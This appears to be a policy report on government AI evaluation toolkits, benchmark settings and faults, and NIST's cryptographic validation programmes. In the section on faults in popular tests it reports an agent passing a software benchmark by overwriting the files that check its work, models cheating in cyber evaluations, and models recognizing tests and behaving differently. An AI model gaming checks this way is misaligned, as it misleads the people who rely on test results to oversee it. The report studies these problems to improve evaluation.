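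Academic researchers have used Inspect for tests that the institute did not write. *BenchMarker* (2026) checks multiple-choice tests for questions that are badly written, that a model may have seen in training, or that it can answer by a shortcut. It replaces Inspect's usual solver with a function that returns the questions, so the scorers look for flaws in the questions instead of grading a model's answers. The paper also names AstaBench, another benchmarking project, as a user of Inspect.

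This is the favourable case in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, where work on the official tool makes other testing easier. But *BenchMarker* is only one example, and its creators say they chose Inspect partly to encourage others to use it.

Inspect also has competitors, such as Stanford University's HELM. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) is a community project to store evaluation results in a common format, whichever framework produced them. Users of Inspect and HELM can export their results to this format. Where sources report different scores for the same model, as they do for Meta's LLaMA, the project keeps both results and records the discrepancy. A firm could then compare its results with a rival's without switching to the rival's framework, which would weaken any lock-in. The project calls evaluation infrastructure a public good because everyone needs it but nobody has enough reason to build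 it alone, which is the usual economic argument for government funding.

Few of these users are weak testers, and the library's maintainers did not build it mainly for weak testers. Their paper, *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025), lists three audiences: researchers who study evaluation and how models improve with scale, analysts who prepare data on models for decision-makers, and technical teams that compare their own systems with industry benchmarks. A clinic that wants to know whether the chatbot it bought gives bad advice fits none of these groups very well. The maintainers also found that judging a test's quality takes a lot of work and often needs expertise in its subject, and a newcomer to a library of 200 tests has to make the same judgment with less expertise.

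The institute's latest release goes some way beyond a framework. Its Engineering Playbook, published in June 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute, sets out how the institute runs its evaluations, in five layers:

- Evaluate covers the framework that runs and scores the tests.
- Isolate covers ways to contain a model's code, with stricter containment for riskier work.
- Connect sits between the researchers and the companies whose models they call, so that an organization can audit the calls and control the cost.
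- Run covers the researcher's working environment, including the machine and the data.
- Scale covers the supercomputing needed to host the largest models with downloadable weights.

The institute says much of this work is invisible and every team attempting serious evaluation does it from scratch. If so, a free framework removes only part of the work of testing agents or very large models. A firm checking a customer-service chatbot needs much less, perhaps only the framework and some control over spending. The institute invites organizations to use single components or to copy the whole design and build "their own AISI". An organization that copied everything would adopt the institute's containment and record-keeping methods as well as its scoring code, along with any weaknesses in them.

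### Veritas and the firms that built it

The published figures for Veritas mostly count the firms that helped make it. The founding members, listed on PR Newswire in November 2019, included MAS, the central bank, along with the banks HSBC and DBS, the insurer AXA and the consultancy EY. MAS was working with 27 institutions by February 2022, according to FinRegLab's *Veritas Industry Consortium Assessment Methodologies for Responsible Use of AI* (2022). Fintech News Singapore reported 31 consortium members when version 2.0 came out in June 2023.

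Accenture and Bank of China did most of the programming for both versions of the toolkit. Mondo Visione reported that four banks supported them on the first version. Four helped with pilot testing of the second. Consortium members did not have to run the software on their own models, and lenders outside the consortium could run it without being counted.

Members tried out the methods in the work published in 2022. Swiss Re and Accenture applied the fairness method to a model that predicts insurance risks. United Overseas Bank, AXA and Accenture applied the ethics and accountability method to customer marketing and insurance fraud detection. Standard Chartered, HSBC and the software company Truera applied the transparency method to credit scoring and marketing.

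Two further trials accompanied version 2.0. Google applied the methods to its fraud detection system for Google Pay in India. Fairness matters there because a system that raises more false alarms for some groups will block more of their legitimate payments. Swiss Re assessed the transparency of a model it uses in underwriting, which means deciding whom to insure and at what price. Caproasia reported that Google also described how it had mapped its own AI principles and practices to those of MAS, and that Swiss Re discussed how transparency could benefit customers and insurers.

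The announcements give no error rates from either trial and no example of a fault that the company found and fixed. They also refer to Veritas's "methodologies", meaning its written procedures, so the trials may have made little use of the software.

Another seven financial institutions tried fitting the Veritas methods into their internal rules for managing AI. FST Media's *New finserv toolkit to foster responsible AI use* lists three lessons from these pilots: firms need one consistent framework across countries, closer control of riskier uses, and training for new AI staff. These are sensible lessons about management, but they don't show whether the institutions' previous fairness tests had missed anything, so they can't support a judgement about baseline quality.

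MAS also worked with IBM and SAS, which sell AI software to financial firms, to build Veritas into their products. This may be the best way to reach firms that are less able to test their AI. A small lender that would never install a Python package might well run a fairness test in software it already has. This could also make testing more uniform, because many lenders would probably keep the vendor's default measure and threshold. The number of IBM and SAS customers that used the feature matters more here than the size of the consortium, but the 2023 announcements came too early to include it.

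There is some evidence of use after 2023. In mid-2024 MAS reviewed how selected banks managed AI model risks and published its observations as *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024). Most of the banks formally assessed fairness where a system could significantly affect individuals. They listed protected characteristics such as gender, race and age, and checked whether the model had used any of them in training. Where necessary, they then measured whether the model disadvantaged a group, and justified any use of the characteristic.

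MAS cites the Veritas toolkit's measures as an example of what a bank might use at the measuring step, without saying how many banks used them. MAS had led Veritas for five years and had good reason to report wide use, so the brief mention is weak evidence that use was modest. It is weak because the paper generally describes practices as those of "most", "some" or "a few" banks without giving numbers.

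The review is better evidence about whether a toolkit narrows testing. Among other tests, banks checked how predictions changed when they altered the inputs, compared performance across groups of customers, looked for patterns in the errors, and tried unusual cases. Some also attacked their own models to see how they would fail. The banks usually set pass thresholds for the particular use, and most tried to collect test data that reflected their own business. None of this suggests that they had cut their testing back to what Veritas covers. But MAS chose the banks and was looking for good practices to share, so it probably wouldn't have included a bank that had stopped testing everything else.

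Veritas had a smaller place in MAS's later work. MAS's handbook-based toolkit of March 2026 came from a separate consortium of 24 firms, according to FF News. Linklaters lists 17 considerations from the accompanying guide for executives. Thorough testing before deployment is one, and others include board oversight, staff training and buying AI from outside suppliers. MAS had planned since 2022 to put the Veritas software into Singapore's general testing kit, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS-led industry consortium publishes assessment methodologies for responsible use of AI*.

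### Seventeen applications in Singapore

The best evidence on whether testers use standard questions comes from the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which Singapore's IMDA and its nonprofit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, began in February 2025. They matched 17 organizations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, according to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. The participants came from Singapore and eight other places and worked in ten industries, including banking and healthcare. Twelve of the applications served people inside the organization and five served outsiders. Most of the applications also had a person involved in the process.

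The AI Verify Foundation required each application to use a language model or a model that also handles other kinds of data, such as images, and to be in service or moving toward it. The testing had to be technical, so checking compliance paperwork did not count, and it had to cover the whole application, not just the model inside it. The tester could not be the organization that built or deployed the application.

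The testers rarely used off-the-shelf question sets, except to check for harmful content in applications that served outsiders. They most often used data made for the particular application. Many also tried to provoke failures, which is called adversarial testing, or simulated unusual situations. They relied mostly on human reviewers and language models to grade the results, and many participants warned that the models' grading needs careful checking.

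MAS had seen something similar at the more advanced banks. A bank that wants a model to summarize customer complaints learns little from the model's score on general summaries, because the complaints mention the bank's own services and the model may never have seen anything like them. The bank has to build a test from its own records or pay experts to write good summaries for comparison.

Free question sets were already available in Moonshot when the pilot began, but the testers mostly used their own. This is evidence against the fear that free test content will make everyone test alike, at least when specialists do the testing. But specialists sell tailored testing, so they had a commercial reason to offer it. A firm testing alone on a small budget might have run the ready-made questions. The foundation's summary describes the testers' data but not their software, so some may have run their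 own questions on Moonshot.

The pilot also suggests that a toolkit removes little of the work of testing. The foundation concluded that nobody has the "right" test data ready, and that both people and AI are needed to produce it. According to a report carried by Singapore's Economic Development Board, human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable* put the total effort at "hundreds of hours". If that means between 200 and 1,000, each application took roughly 12 to 59 hours on average. A toolkit can save programming time, but people still have to decide what counts as a good answer in a setting such as a hospital or an airport.

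Some participants asked for industry standards on what to test and how, and for a way to accredit testers. IMDA responded with a Starter Kit, a set of voluntary guidelines that covers the same four risks as its rebuilt version of Moonshot. The AI Verify Foundation planned to incorporate both the guidelines and the pilot's findings into its open-source kit.

The four risks only partly match those that interested most deployers, which were accuracy and robustness, compliance with the rules for their particular use, and content safety. The Starter Kit addresses made-up answers and undesirable content, but a kit for general use can't contain the rules for every bank or hospital. If narrowing occurs, compliance with sector rules would be a good place to look for it.

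IMDA and the foundation have continued the matching scheme since July 2025 as the *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). Its later participants could use the Starter Kit from the beginning, unlike the first 17. Comparing the two groups' test plans would show whether testing for sector rules became less common, though other things will have changed in the meantime.

### Whether anyone dropped a test

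Apollo is the clearest case of a tester abandoning something after adopting a government toolkit, and it abandoned code, not test questions. Interviews could show whether other testers have gone further and abandoned test questions. *Audit Cards* (2025) reports interviews with people who build, analyse or use AI evaluations. The interviewers asked everyone what would make them doubt an evaluation's quality, whether laws or industry norms were a good way to control quality, and what was holding evaluations back. The answers could reveal attitudes to standard tests, but they would reveal a discarded test only if an interviewee happened to mention one.

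There are no published figures on how many tests firms gave up, or even on how many firms use a toolkit regularly.

| Toolkit | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | 240+ contributors, June 2026 | People whose changes went into the code |
| Inspect Evals | 200+ tests, June 2026 | Tests on offer, whether or not anyone runs them |
| Veritas | 31 members, June 2023 | Organizations in the consortium |
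| Veritas | 7 institutions, June 2023 | Pilots of the methods within internal rules |
| Moonshot | 17 applications, May 2025 | Outside tests in a pilot meant partly to guide Moonshot's development |

All five figures, and many of the endorsements, come from the organizations that make or sponsor the toolkits. For example, AI Verify Foundation's *What our general members say* collects statements from companies such as Adobe about why they joined, but joining is not evidence about test results. Apollo's account is more useful because Apollo wrote it itself and included its doubts, though it also hoped to persuade others to adopt Inspect.

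Even a better count of users would not show how much the kits help, because firms choose whether to adopt them. Suppose a survey found that firms with a kit catch 80% of the flaws in their products and firms without one catch 50%. If the adopters were already catching 75% because they cared more about testing, the kit added only five of the 30 percentage points between the two groups. Firms might instead adopt a kit because their testing is poor, and then a useful kit could look worthless when its users are compared with competent firms that never needed it.

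IMDA could arrange a fair comparison without much difficulty by offering the Starter Kit to a randomly chosen half of the next firms in its sandbox and letting the rest begin as they normally would. A separate team would then look for faults in all the applications. Any faults the firms had missed would be evidence on baseline quality and homogenization, and the firms' test plans would be evidence on narrowing. Seventeen applications would be too few to detect a small effect, so IMDA would need several rounds.

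### Commercial testers

Free state tools could also take business from the companies that sell testing, including the specialists who write the tailored tests. The most detailed account of that market is the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) from DSIT, the British government department that houses the AI Security Institute. It counted 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market and estimated that they contributed £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. Assurance includes testing and other ways of measuring and explaining whether an AI system deserves trust. Independent firms that check other companies' systems make up a relatively small part of the market. DSIT expected the whole market to pass £18.8 billion by 2035 if the barriers to adopting AI come down.

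DSIT consulted assurance firms while preparing the roadmap. According to ICAEW, the accountants' professional body, the main difficulties DSIT found were uncertain quality, a shortage of skilled people, poor access to information, and the speed at which AI changes. The list does not include competition from free government tools. This is mildly reassuring, but DSIT gives away such tools itself, so it was perhaps unlikely to list them as a difficulty.

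A free framework does little to solve most of these difficulties. It can't give an outside tester access to a developer's system or determine what makes a good test of a medical chatbot. It might slightly ease the shortage of skills. Apollo hoped that teams using the same framework would find it easier to share expertise, and a tester who learned Inspect at one firm could use it at the next.

A government toolkit could make it harder for buyers to tell good AI testers from bad ones. Until buyers have a better way to judge, a careless firm could advertise that it uses the government's own software and look much like a careful one. The law firm Burges Salmon notes that Britain's national accreditation body does not yet accredit the existing certificates for AI assurance. Accrediting the testing firms themselves would be one remedy, but another law firm, Wiggin (2025), reports that the roadmap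 describes the market as too young for general requirements on their practices and skills. The government chose to develop the profession first. The planned steps include a skills framework and a study of how testers get information from developers, according to the trade body techUK. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) reports that a consortium for this work started in June 2026 with BCS, the professional body for computing.

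The effect of a free kit on a tester probably depends on what the tester sells. METR builds on Inspect, and the 16 firms in Singapore mostly sold judgement and tailored data, which a free framework makes cheaper to deliver. Advai, a commercial AI testing company, joined the AI Verify Foundation. A company that mainly sells a general testing framework is in a harder position, because it has to charge for something that two governments give away. If free kits were displacing such software, its sales would fall while sales of expert testing held steady or grew. DSIT's total for 2024 combines the two, so it can't show whether this happened that year.

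## Experiments and checks on shared AI tests

Researchers have rerun popular AI tests under different settings and checked them for faults, which gives some evidence of what happens to results when many people use the same test. Universities and companies wrote most of these tests, but government-backed libraries distribute many of them.

### Copying a test into a library

To add a published test to Inspect Evals, contributors rewrite its code to run on Inspect. According to *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, which three maintainers wrote after running the library for eight months, contributors then run a leading model on the new version and compare its score with the published one. A difference of more than 5% needs investigating. Such differences are fairly common because researchers tend not to publish exactly how they set up the model.

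The paper does not specify whether "+/-5% deviation" means five percentage points or 5% of the published score. For a published score of 40%, the acceptable range would be 35% to 45% under the first reading and 38% to 42% under the second.

Either way the check is rough, because running a whole test can be expensive and contributors often run a random sample instead, spending at most $100 or covering 10% to 20% of the data. Suppose a model gets exactly half the questions right on a 1,000-question test. A contributor who checks a perfect copy of the test on 100 questions will, by chance, get a score more than five points off about a quarter of the time. If the copy has a bug that lowers the model's score by ten points, the sample score will still be within five points of the published one about one time in six. The maintainers acknowledge that sampling adds noise and can miss rare but important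 cases.

Even a perfect match shows only that the copy behaves like the original. If the original code marks some correct answers wrong, a faithful copy will too. The maintainers say bugs in the original code are a recurring problem, so they also read the logs to confirm that a leading model or a person can complete the tasks. This catches broken tools and some cheating.

A shared test library can spread both faults and corrections. Until a maintainer fixes a bad scoring rule, everyone who runs the test gets scores with the same error. After that, everyone who updates gets the fix, including firms that would never have noticed the problem. The maintainers warn that a central library could become a single point of failure, spread errors across the research community, or create "evaluation monocultures" that miss important abilities. They did not measure any of these risks.

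A small joint exercise shows how separate versions of a test can expose a fault. In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. All three gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and two of them used the same eight examples. Their scores still differed by more than five points.

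The teams compared code and logs and found that they had used different methods to extract the final answer from the model's text and set different limits on the length of its reasoning. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%. More than half of the mistakes Singapore first attributed to the model were therefore due to how the test was run.

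If all three institutes had run Singapore's original code, they would all have got about 90% and had no reason to look for a fault. But once they had found the fault, a shared library would have been the quickest way to get the fix to everyone else. This suggests a government should keep the library but pay a few outsiders to write some of the same tests independently.

The institutes ran their tests on both Inspect and Moonshot, but the network did not attribute the gap to either platform. A private company could easily have made a mistake with either the rule for extracting an answer, which is part of the test's content, or the length limit, which is a framework setting.

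### How far settings move a score

The same exercise included SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. The British team gave the model basic instructions and no examples, and it scored 73.3 out of 100. The Singaporean team added four examples and got 77.5. The American team had the model reason step by step, spent extra time tuning the instructions to the test, and got 82.7. None of these scores is a mistake. A toolkit with one of these prompts as its default would make its users' scores easier to compare, but the choice of prompt could shift all of them by about nine points.

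The limit on how much computing a model may use can matter even more. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), raised the number of tokens a model could use on each task. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The researchers built the experiment in Inspect and gave six leading models the same simple agent setup on five tests. The models could submit up to 999 answers per task. In half of the attempts, they learned whether each answer was right.

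| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
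| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two large gains are averages over models that differed a lot, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. McFadyen and colleagues also credited a model if any of its submissions was right, even when the model could not have identified the correct one. They report that counting only the first or last submission lowered scores on most tests. Allowing resubmission alone added between 6 and 17 points, depending on the test. On HealthBench it added 14 points, while a larger token limit added almost nothing.

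The same framework produced both the low and the high scores, so the difference came from how the testers set it up. A firm that accepts a test's default limit may never learn that its product can do more. This is a bigger problem when testing for dangerous abilities, where a low score is reassuring, than when a bank checks whether its chatbot answers customers correctly within a normal budget.

A limit that was generous when a kit came out can also become too tight as models improve. UK AISI estimates how long a hacking task models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, and it used to allow them 2.5 million tokens per task. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit to 50 million tokens increased the estimate for the best models from about 2 hours to about 14. It also made the trend for models released over the past year about 60% steeper.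 The government body's earlier limit had made progress look slower than it was. But UK AISI had said when it published the earlier figures that the limit might understate what models could do, and its own staff measured by how much.

A year earlier, a limit of 2.5 million tokens had seemed sufficient. The network's third joint exercise, summarized in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* (July 2025), tested two models with downloadable weights on two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and Intercode. Doubling the limit to 5 million tokens led to almost no additional successes. The full report, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found that the gains had already levelled off before 1 million. One model used its whole allowance on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, but didn't do much better with a larger allowance. A toolkit maker who relied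 on this evidence would have set a limit that, within a year, was too low for the strongest models.

The choice of test affected the results more than the other settings the institutes varied, including prompts, tools and limits. Most of those settings had no clear effect. The exception was temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. One of the two models did worse at high temperatures, though UK AISI's summary and the full report differ on which one. The exercise covered only two models and a few variations of each setting, so it could easily have missed smaller effects.

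Step-by-step prompting was part of the American team's successful approach to SQuAD, but it seemed to hurt performance on Intercode, where one model scored 62.0% with it and 67.5% without it. A prompt that is a good default for one test may therefore be a poor one for another.

A good default number of attempts could help weak testers. On about half of the Intercode tasks, each model succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others. A firm that ran each task once could get a noticeably different score the next day and think its product had changed. Seah and colleagues found that the uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. A kit that ran every task five times by default would save a small firm from working out how many attempts it needs, though it would need five times as much computing as a single run.

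Settings can also change which product looks better. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions that most people find easy, and varied how much each model reasoned before answering. Its strictest measure is the share of question groups that a model gets right every time. With little reasoning, Google's Gemini 4 Neon led OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on this measure by 86.8% to 74.3%. With the most reasoning, GPT-6.2 Astra led by 92.4% to 85.8%, although chance may explain part of that smaller gap. A government kit that fixed the amount of reasoning for everybody could unintentionally favour one company's products.

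*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the network now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), recommends always scoring different models' answers in the same way. Whether to give the models identical prompts and settings depends on the purpose of the test. Testers should hold a prompt constant if they want to know how well it works, but adapt it to each model if they want to know the most that model can do. Under this advice, a kit could standardize its scoring rules and still let firms change the rest.

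These problems would exist without government toolkits. AI researcher Noam Brown makes a similar case against single-number scores in a 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*. The main difference with an official default is that more testers may accept it without trying another.

### Faults in popular tests

Better settings don't help if the test itself is faulty. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), four of whom worked at the UK institute, audited ten popular tests of AI agents in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. Seven had tasks that an agent could complete without the ability being tested, and seven had scoring that could misjudge whether the agent had completed the task. All ten had gaps in the documentation of their methods and weaknesses.

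One of the tests, τ-bench, has an agent handle customer requests for an airline. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent passes if the booking records stay the same. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that does nothing therefore scores 38%. An agent built on GPT-4o, a leading model when the test came out, scored 35%. In SWE-Lancer, a test of software engineering, an agent could score 100% without doing any of the tasks by overwriting the files that checked its work with a check that 1 equals 1.

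Faults can also make agents look worse than they are. OSWorld includes tasks on live websites, and 13 of the 46 tasks in its web-browser section had broken because the sites had changed since the test came out. This lowered one agent's score by 28 points. A shared library helps because a maintainer can repair the tasks once for everybody.

Zhu and colleagues deliberately chose popular tests, so their results don't show that 70% of all agent tests are faulty. But firms are most likely to use popular tests, and these had faults despite the attention they had received. The faults varied a lot in size. In WebArena, another test that uses websites, they inflated scores by 1.4 to 5.2 points.

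Universities and companies wrote the ten tests, so governments did not introduce these faults. But one of the ten, Cybench, is in Inspect Evals, and the institutes used it in their third joint exercise. When a government adds a test to an official-looking library, people may trust the test more than anyone's checks have justified. Zhu and colleagues turned the findings of their audit into a checklist and applied it to CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on websites. One of the test's rules counted a type of attack as successful if the word SLEEP appeared in the database's log, even if the database had never run the command. Correcting this and another fault reduced overestimation by 33 percentage points. If a government applied such a checklist before adding a test to its library, it would help every later user, including those who could not do the audit themselves.

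Answer keys can be wrong as well. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) cites a later analysis that found about 30% of the test's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. A model that answered those questions correctly would lose marks, and a firm that adjusted its product to match the key would make the product worse.

Language models that grade the answers can also introduce faults. In the third joint exercise's tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which Singapore ran on Moonshot, two language models judged whether agents had behaved safely. One judge's verdicts differed from those of human reviewers about 23% of the time, and the other's about 28%. In most languages the judges were more lenient than the reviewers. If many firms use the same lenient judge, they will all tend to miss the same unsafe behaviour, even if each firm writes its own questions. A kit with a default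 judge could therefore lead to the kind of joint miss described in the ten-firm example.

Agents can also run into bugs in the test environment. In the hacking part of the exercise, the two models did so on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks were still solvable, so the bugs do not explain every failure, but they may have lowered the scores. In July 2026, UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reported cheating by models in all of the institute's cyber capability evaluations. Even a well-funded government tester running its own software has to read what the models did before it can trust the scores. A small firm that looks only at the final score would probably miss both the bugs and the cheating.

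### What fixed, public questions hide

Published test questions and their answers can end up in a model's training data. If a model can answer 60% of a test's questions on its own and has memorized the answers to a random fifth of the test, it will score 68% (all of the memorized fifth and 60% of the rest). No one can tell from the score alone that memorization added eight points.

NAAIMES warns that a model that has trained on a test's questions, or even just on its format, may do better than it would on new material, but doesn't estimate by how much. It also lists searching online for answers during a test as one of the shortcuts testers should watch for, and suggests turning off internet access unless the task needs it. A framework can turn off access by default, but this doesn't help when a model has already trained on the questions.

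The maintainers of Inspect Evals call leakage a persistent problem, and it is especially hard for an open library to avoid. They found no standard way to get access to private test sets and struggled to obtain results on them. An open library therefore tends to fill up with public tests, whose questions are the most likely to leak. Inspect Evals probably added little to the leakage of its many tests that were already public. A government would be more responsible for leakage if it wrote new questions and published them itself.

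*Humanity's First Exam* helps show how much inconsistency a score on fixed questions can hide, although it doesn't measure leakage. Kelly and colleagues wrote 136 groups of four questions, each with an original and three variants that change details such as the names, the order of the clauses or the layout of a picture. They asked 18 models each question six times. The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each (16 correct answers in total). The five models averaged 86%.

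Much of the drop comes from the stricter standard. A model that got each answer right 97% of the time, independently, would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The real models did better because their mistakes clustered on a small number of questions. A model that had memorized leaked originals should also find them easier than the variants, but the two were about equally hard. So the fall from about 97% to 86% shows how much a single try overstates a model's consistency. The closest sign of memorization is that about 8% of the wrong answers either accepted a false premise or fitted a more familiar question than the one asked, such as the textbook answer to a riddle with a changed condition.

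A fixed set of questions is risky when many firms share it, as one group of four variants of a spatial reasoning question shows. On one variant, 15 of the 18 models made mistakes, and 78 of the 108 answers were wrong. On the other three combined, only 11 of 324 answers were wrong. If a toolkit included one of those three but not the difficult variant, firms using any of the 18 models would almost always pass, and nearly all of them would miss the same weakness. In 83 of the 122 groups where at least two models failed, a single question accounted for at least half of the wrong answers. Firms that each wrote their own version of the question would have a better chance of finding the problem, provided some of them told the others.

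Kelly and colleagues chose their questions because other, mostly older models had failed them, so an ordinary set would probably have fewer questions of this kind. About three-quarters of the mistakes were errors in reading images, which matter little to a firm with a text-only product. Still, the finding supports running several versions of each question, and a framework could make this fairly easy. Asking four versions four times each requires 16 times as many answers as asking one version once, which is cheap for short questions but expensive for tasks that use millions of tokens.

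Some models also show signs of recognizing when they are being tested, and may behave differently as a result. NAAIMES advises testers to report when a model mentions being tested, but notes that a model may recognize a test without saying so. A widely used kit could make the problem worse if models became familiar with its prompts and settings, though nobody seems to have measured this.

Finally, a kit can steer firms towards whatever is easy to score. NAAIMES, whose members include the British and Singaporean governments, warns that automation favours abilities a machine can grade, even when they are only a stand-in for what the tester cares about. Results from the joint exercises suggest what a firm could miss. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the second exercise, which used conversations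 to test whether models follow safety rules in different languages. The highest pass rates were about 99%. In the third exercise, where models acted as agents with tools, the highest rates were about 60% to 70%, and only for a few combinations of model and risk. The models and topics also differed, so the use of tools may explain only part of the gap. But a firm that gave a chatbot access to customers' accounts after running only the conversational test would have had little warning from the score of how the chatbot might fail when using tools.

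## Three decades of US government tests for cryptographic software

The AI toolkits are only a few years old, so nobody has watched products change under official tests for long. The record is much longer for cryptographic software, which keeps data secret and reveals tampering. In July 1995, NIST and Canada's Communications Security Establishment set up two programmes to test it. Unlike the AI toolkits, these tests have a pass mark, and US federal agencies generally have to use cryptography that has passed.

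### How a product gets its certificate

The Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program tests implementations, which are vendors' own versions of the code for published algorithms. These algorithms include ciphers, which scramble messages, and hash functions, which turn a message of any length into a short fingerprint called a hash. A hash lets the recipient of a file check that nobody has altered it, because changing even one bit should change the hash.

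The Cryptographic Module Validation Program tests modules, the hardware or software that runs the algorithms, including the parts that create and store secret keys or resist physical tampering. A module may be a smart card, a radio or one component of a web browser. The tests come from the FIPS 140 standard, now at version 140-3, which sets four levels of security. A module can pass only after its algorithms have passed their own tests.

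NIST writes a test suite for every algorithm it approves. Its *2007 Annual Report* describes the main types of test. A known answer test gives the code chosen inputs and compares each output with the correct one. A Monte Carlo test runs the whole implementation on pseudorandom data, typically using each output as the next input so that one error makes the final output wrong. It can catch faults that the chosen inputs miss, such as allocating too little memory. Another type uses messages long enough that the code must carry information from one block of data to the next.

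Accredited private laboratories run the tests, and vendors choose among them. There were seven laboratories in 2002 and 14 by 2007. NIST's software automates the algorithm tests. For a module, the laboratory works through a detailed list of requirements and sends a report to the two governments, whose reviewers may ask for more testing before they issue a certificate. NIST wrote the requirements so that different laboratories would reach the same result. One benefit of this deliberate homogenization is that vendors can't shop around for an easier test.

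Vendors that want to sell to the government can hardly avoid the testing, although NIST calls it voluntary. Federal agencies must use validated modules to protect sensitive unclassified information unless the National Security Agency has separately approved the cryptography, and agencies cannot waive this rule. A single module can be part of hundreds of products, so one certificate can cover a lot of software, and a flaw that the tests miss can affect all of it.

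### What the laboratories found

In 2002 Annabelle Lee, then director of the module programme, presented results from the laboratories. According to Route Fifty's *FIPS testing finds lots of mistakes in crypto IT*, 80 of 164 modules had security flaws, in areas such as key management, random number generation and physical security. Another 88 of 332 algorithm implementations also had security flaws. Documentation errors were more common, affecting about two-thirds of the algorithms and almost all the products.

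Later NIST documents give several different percentages, and their dates are easy to confuse.

| Source | Modules with security flaws | Algorithm implementations with security flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Lee's talk, 2002 | 49% (80 of 164) | 27% (88 of 332) |
| Annual reports for fiscal 2007 and 2008 | 48% | 27% |
| Archived web page, written around 2009 | Not given | 27% |
| Handouts, 2011 | 61% | 8% |
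| Annual report for fiscal 2011 | 61% | 8% |

The figures for 2007 and 2008 are almost certainly the ones from 2002. NIST had issued more than 4,000 algorithm validations since then, so fresh counts would be unlikely to give nearly the same pair of percentages in both years. The text of the archived page is older than the handouts, because NIST listed its accomplishments there "as of 2009". The archive's copy dates from October 2012, so the page's 27% failure rate can be mistaken for a rise after 2011.

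The 8% comes from a NIST handout, *ITL's Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program (CAVP)*, and the 61% from its companion, *ITL's Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)*. NIST described both figures as the latest statistics it collected quarterly from the laboratories. It didn't give the underlying counts, so the 8% could cover a single quarter or every implementation since 1995. The difference matters little, because even if the 8% covers all of the roughly 8,700 validations up to that point, about 700 implementations had flaws, and excluding the 88 from Lee's count leaves a rate of about 7% for the rest.

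Vendors corrected these flaws during testing, so faulty products improved before they were certified. This is close to the evidence of better baseline quality that is missing for the AI toolkits. The algorithm programme also caught more flaws as it grew, even though a smaller share of implementations failed. NIST validated an average of 57 implementations a year up to September 2001, and a 27% failure rate would mean about 15 flawed ones a year. In fiscal 2011 it validated 1,669, and an 8% failure rate would mean about 134.

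NIST claimed in 2007 that, without the programmes, the government would have had only "a 50-50 chance" of buying correctly implemented cryptography. That estimate is probably too pessimistic. Some vendors would have tested more carefully if they had not planned to hire a laboratory, and customers would have found some of the flaws themselves. A module can also fail because of its physical casing even though its cryptography works. Still, vendors had thought the products they submitted were ready, so many of the flaws would probably have reached customers.

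### Why fewer algorithms failed

The fall from 27% to 8% is too large to be chance. Programmers may have become better at writing cryptographic code, or vendors may have run the published tests themselves and fixed their mistakes before going to a laboratory. Vendors may also have submitted easier products.

The mix of algorithms changed. Lee's count of 332 implementations is close to the 339 that NIST had validated by September 2001, so it probably covers the programme's first six years. About two-thirds of those 339 were for the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher from the 1970s, or its successor, Triple DES. NIST's *Computer Security Division Annual Report* shows that by fiscal 2011 DES had disappeared and Triple DES made up only about a tenth of validations, while about two-thirds were for algorithms that the programme had not validated before fiscal 2002, such as the cipher AES.

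The change in the mix of algorithms probably can't explain the whole fall in the failure rate. In fiscal 2011, 32% of validations were for algorithms that were already in the programme by 2001. If those still failed at the old average rate of 26.5%, they alone would have produced an overall failure rate of 8.5% (0.32 × 26.5%). The mix could then explain the whole fall only if the newer algorithms passed every time, which seems unlikely. It could explain more if most of the early failures were in DES, but NIST gave only one rate for all algorithms.

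The module certificates suggest that the share going to experienced vendors changed little. By 2002 NIST had issued about 260 certificates to 60 companies, so about 77% went to a company that already had one. Between then and late 2011, the share was about 80%. Vendors may, however, have reused more code, which would lower the failure rate without most of them becoming any better at cryptography. If fifty products contain the same well-tested library, all fifty can pass because one team did its work properly.

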